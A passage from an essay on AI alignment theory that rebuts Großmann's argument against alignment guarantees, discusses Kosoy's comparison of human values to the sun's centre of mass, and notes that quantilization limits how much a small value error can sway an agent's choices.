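The best answer to Großmann's argument is that a developer needs a guarantee for one system, not a procedure that can certify every system. Worst-case results don't rule out such a guarantee, just as they don't rule out proofs about programs designed to be proved correct. Repetition doesn't rule it out either, if the bound is strict enough. Großmann accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, and he discusses guaranteed safe AI as a counterargument. He replies that its guarantees depend on the specification and the world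 model, but this is true of every proof about a physical system. His argument is strongest against the idea that a single certificate could permanently settle whether AI is safe.

He also argues that alignment isn't well defined. Kosoy answers this kind of objection by pointing out that anyone who calls an AI unsafe or misaligned already assumes that people have values. She compares values to the sun's centre of mass. Nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers still use its centre of mass in their calculations.

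The comparison works for the sun because the doubtful particles hardly affect the result. A small ambiguity in values can matter far more. In the example with a million actions, a mistake about one action determined every choice when the assistant chose the highest-scoring action, but only one choice in a thousand under quantilization. Whether human values are defined well enough for a guarantee therefore depends partly on how strongly the agent optimizes them.
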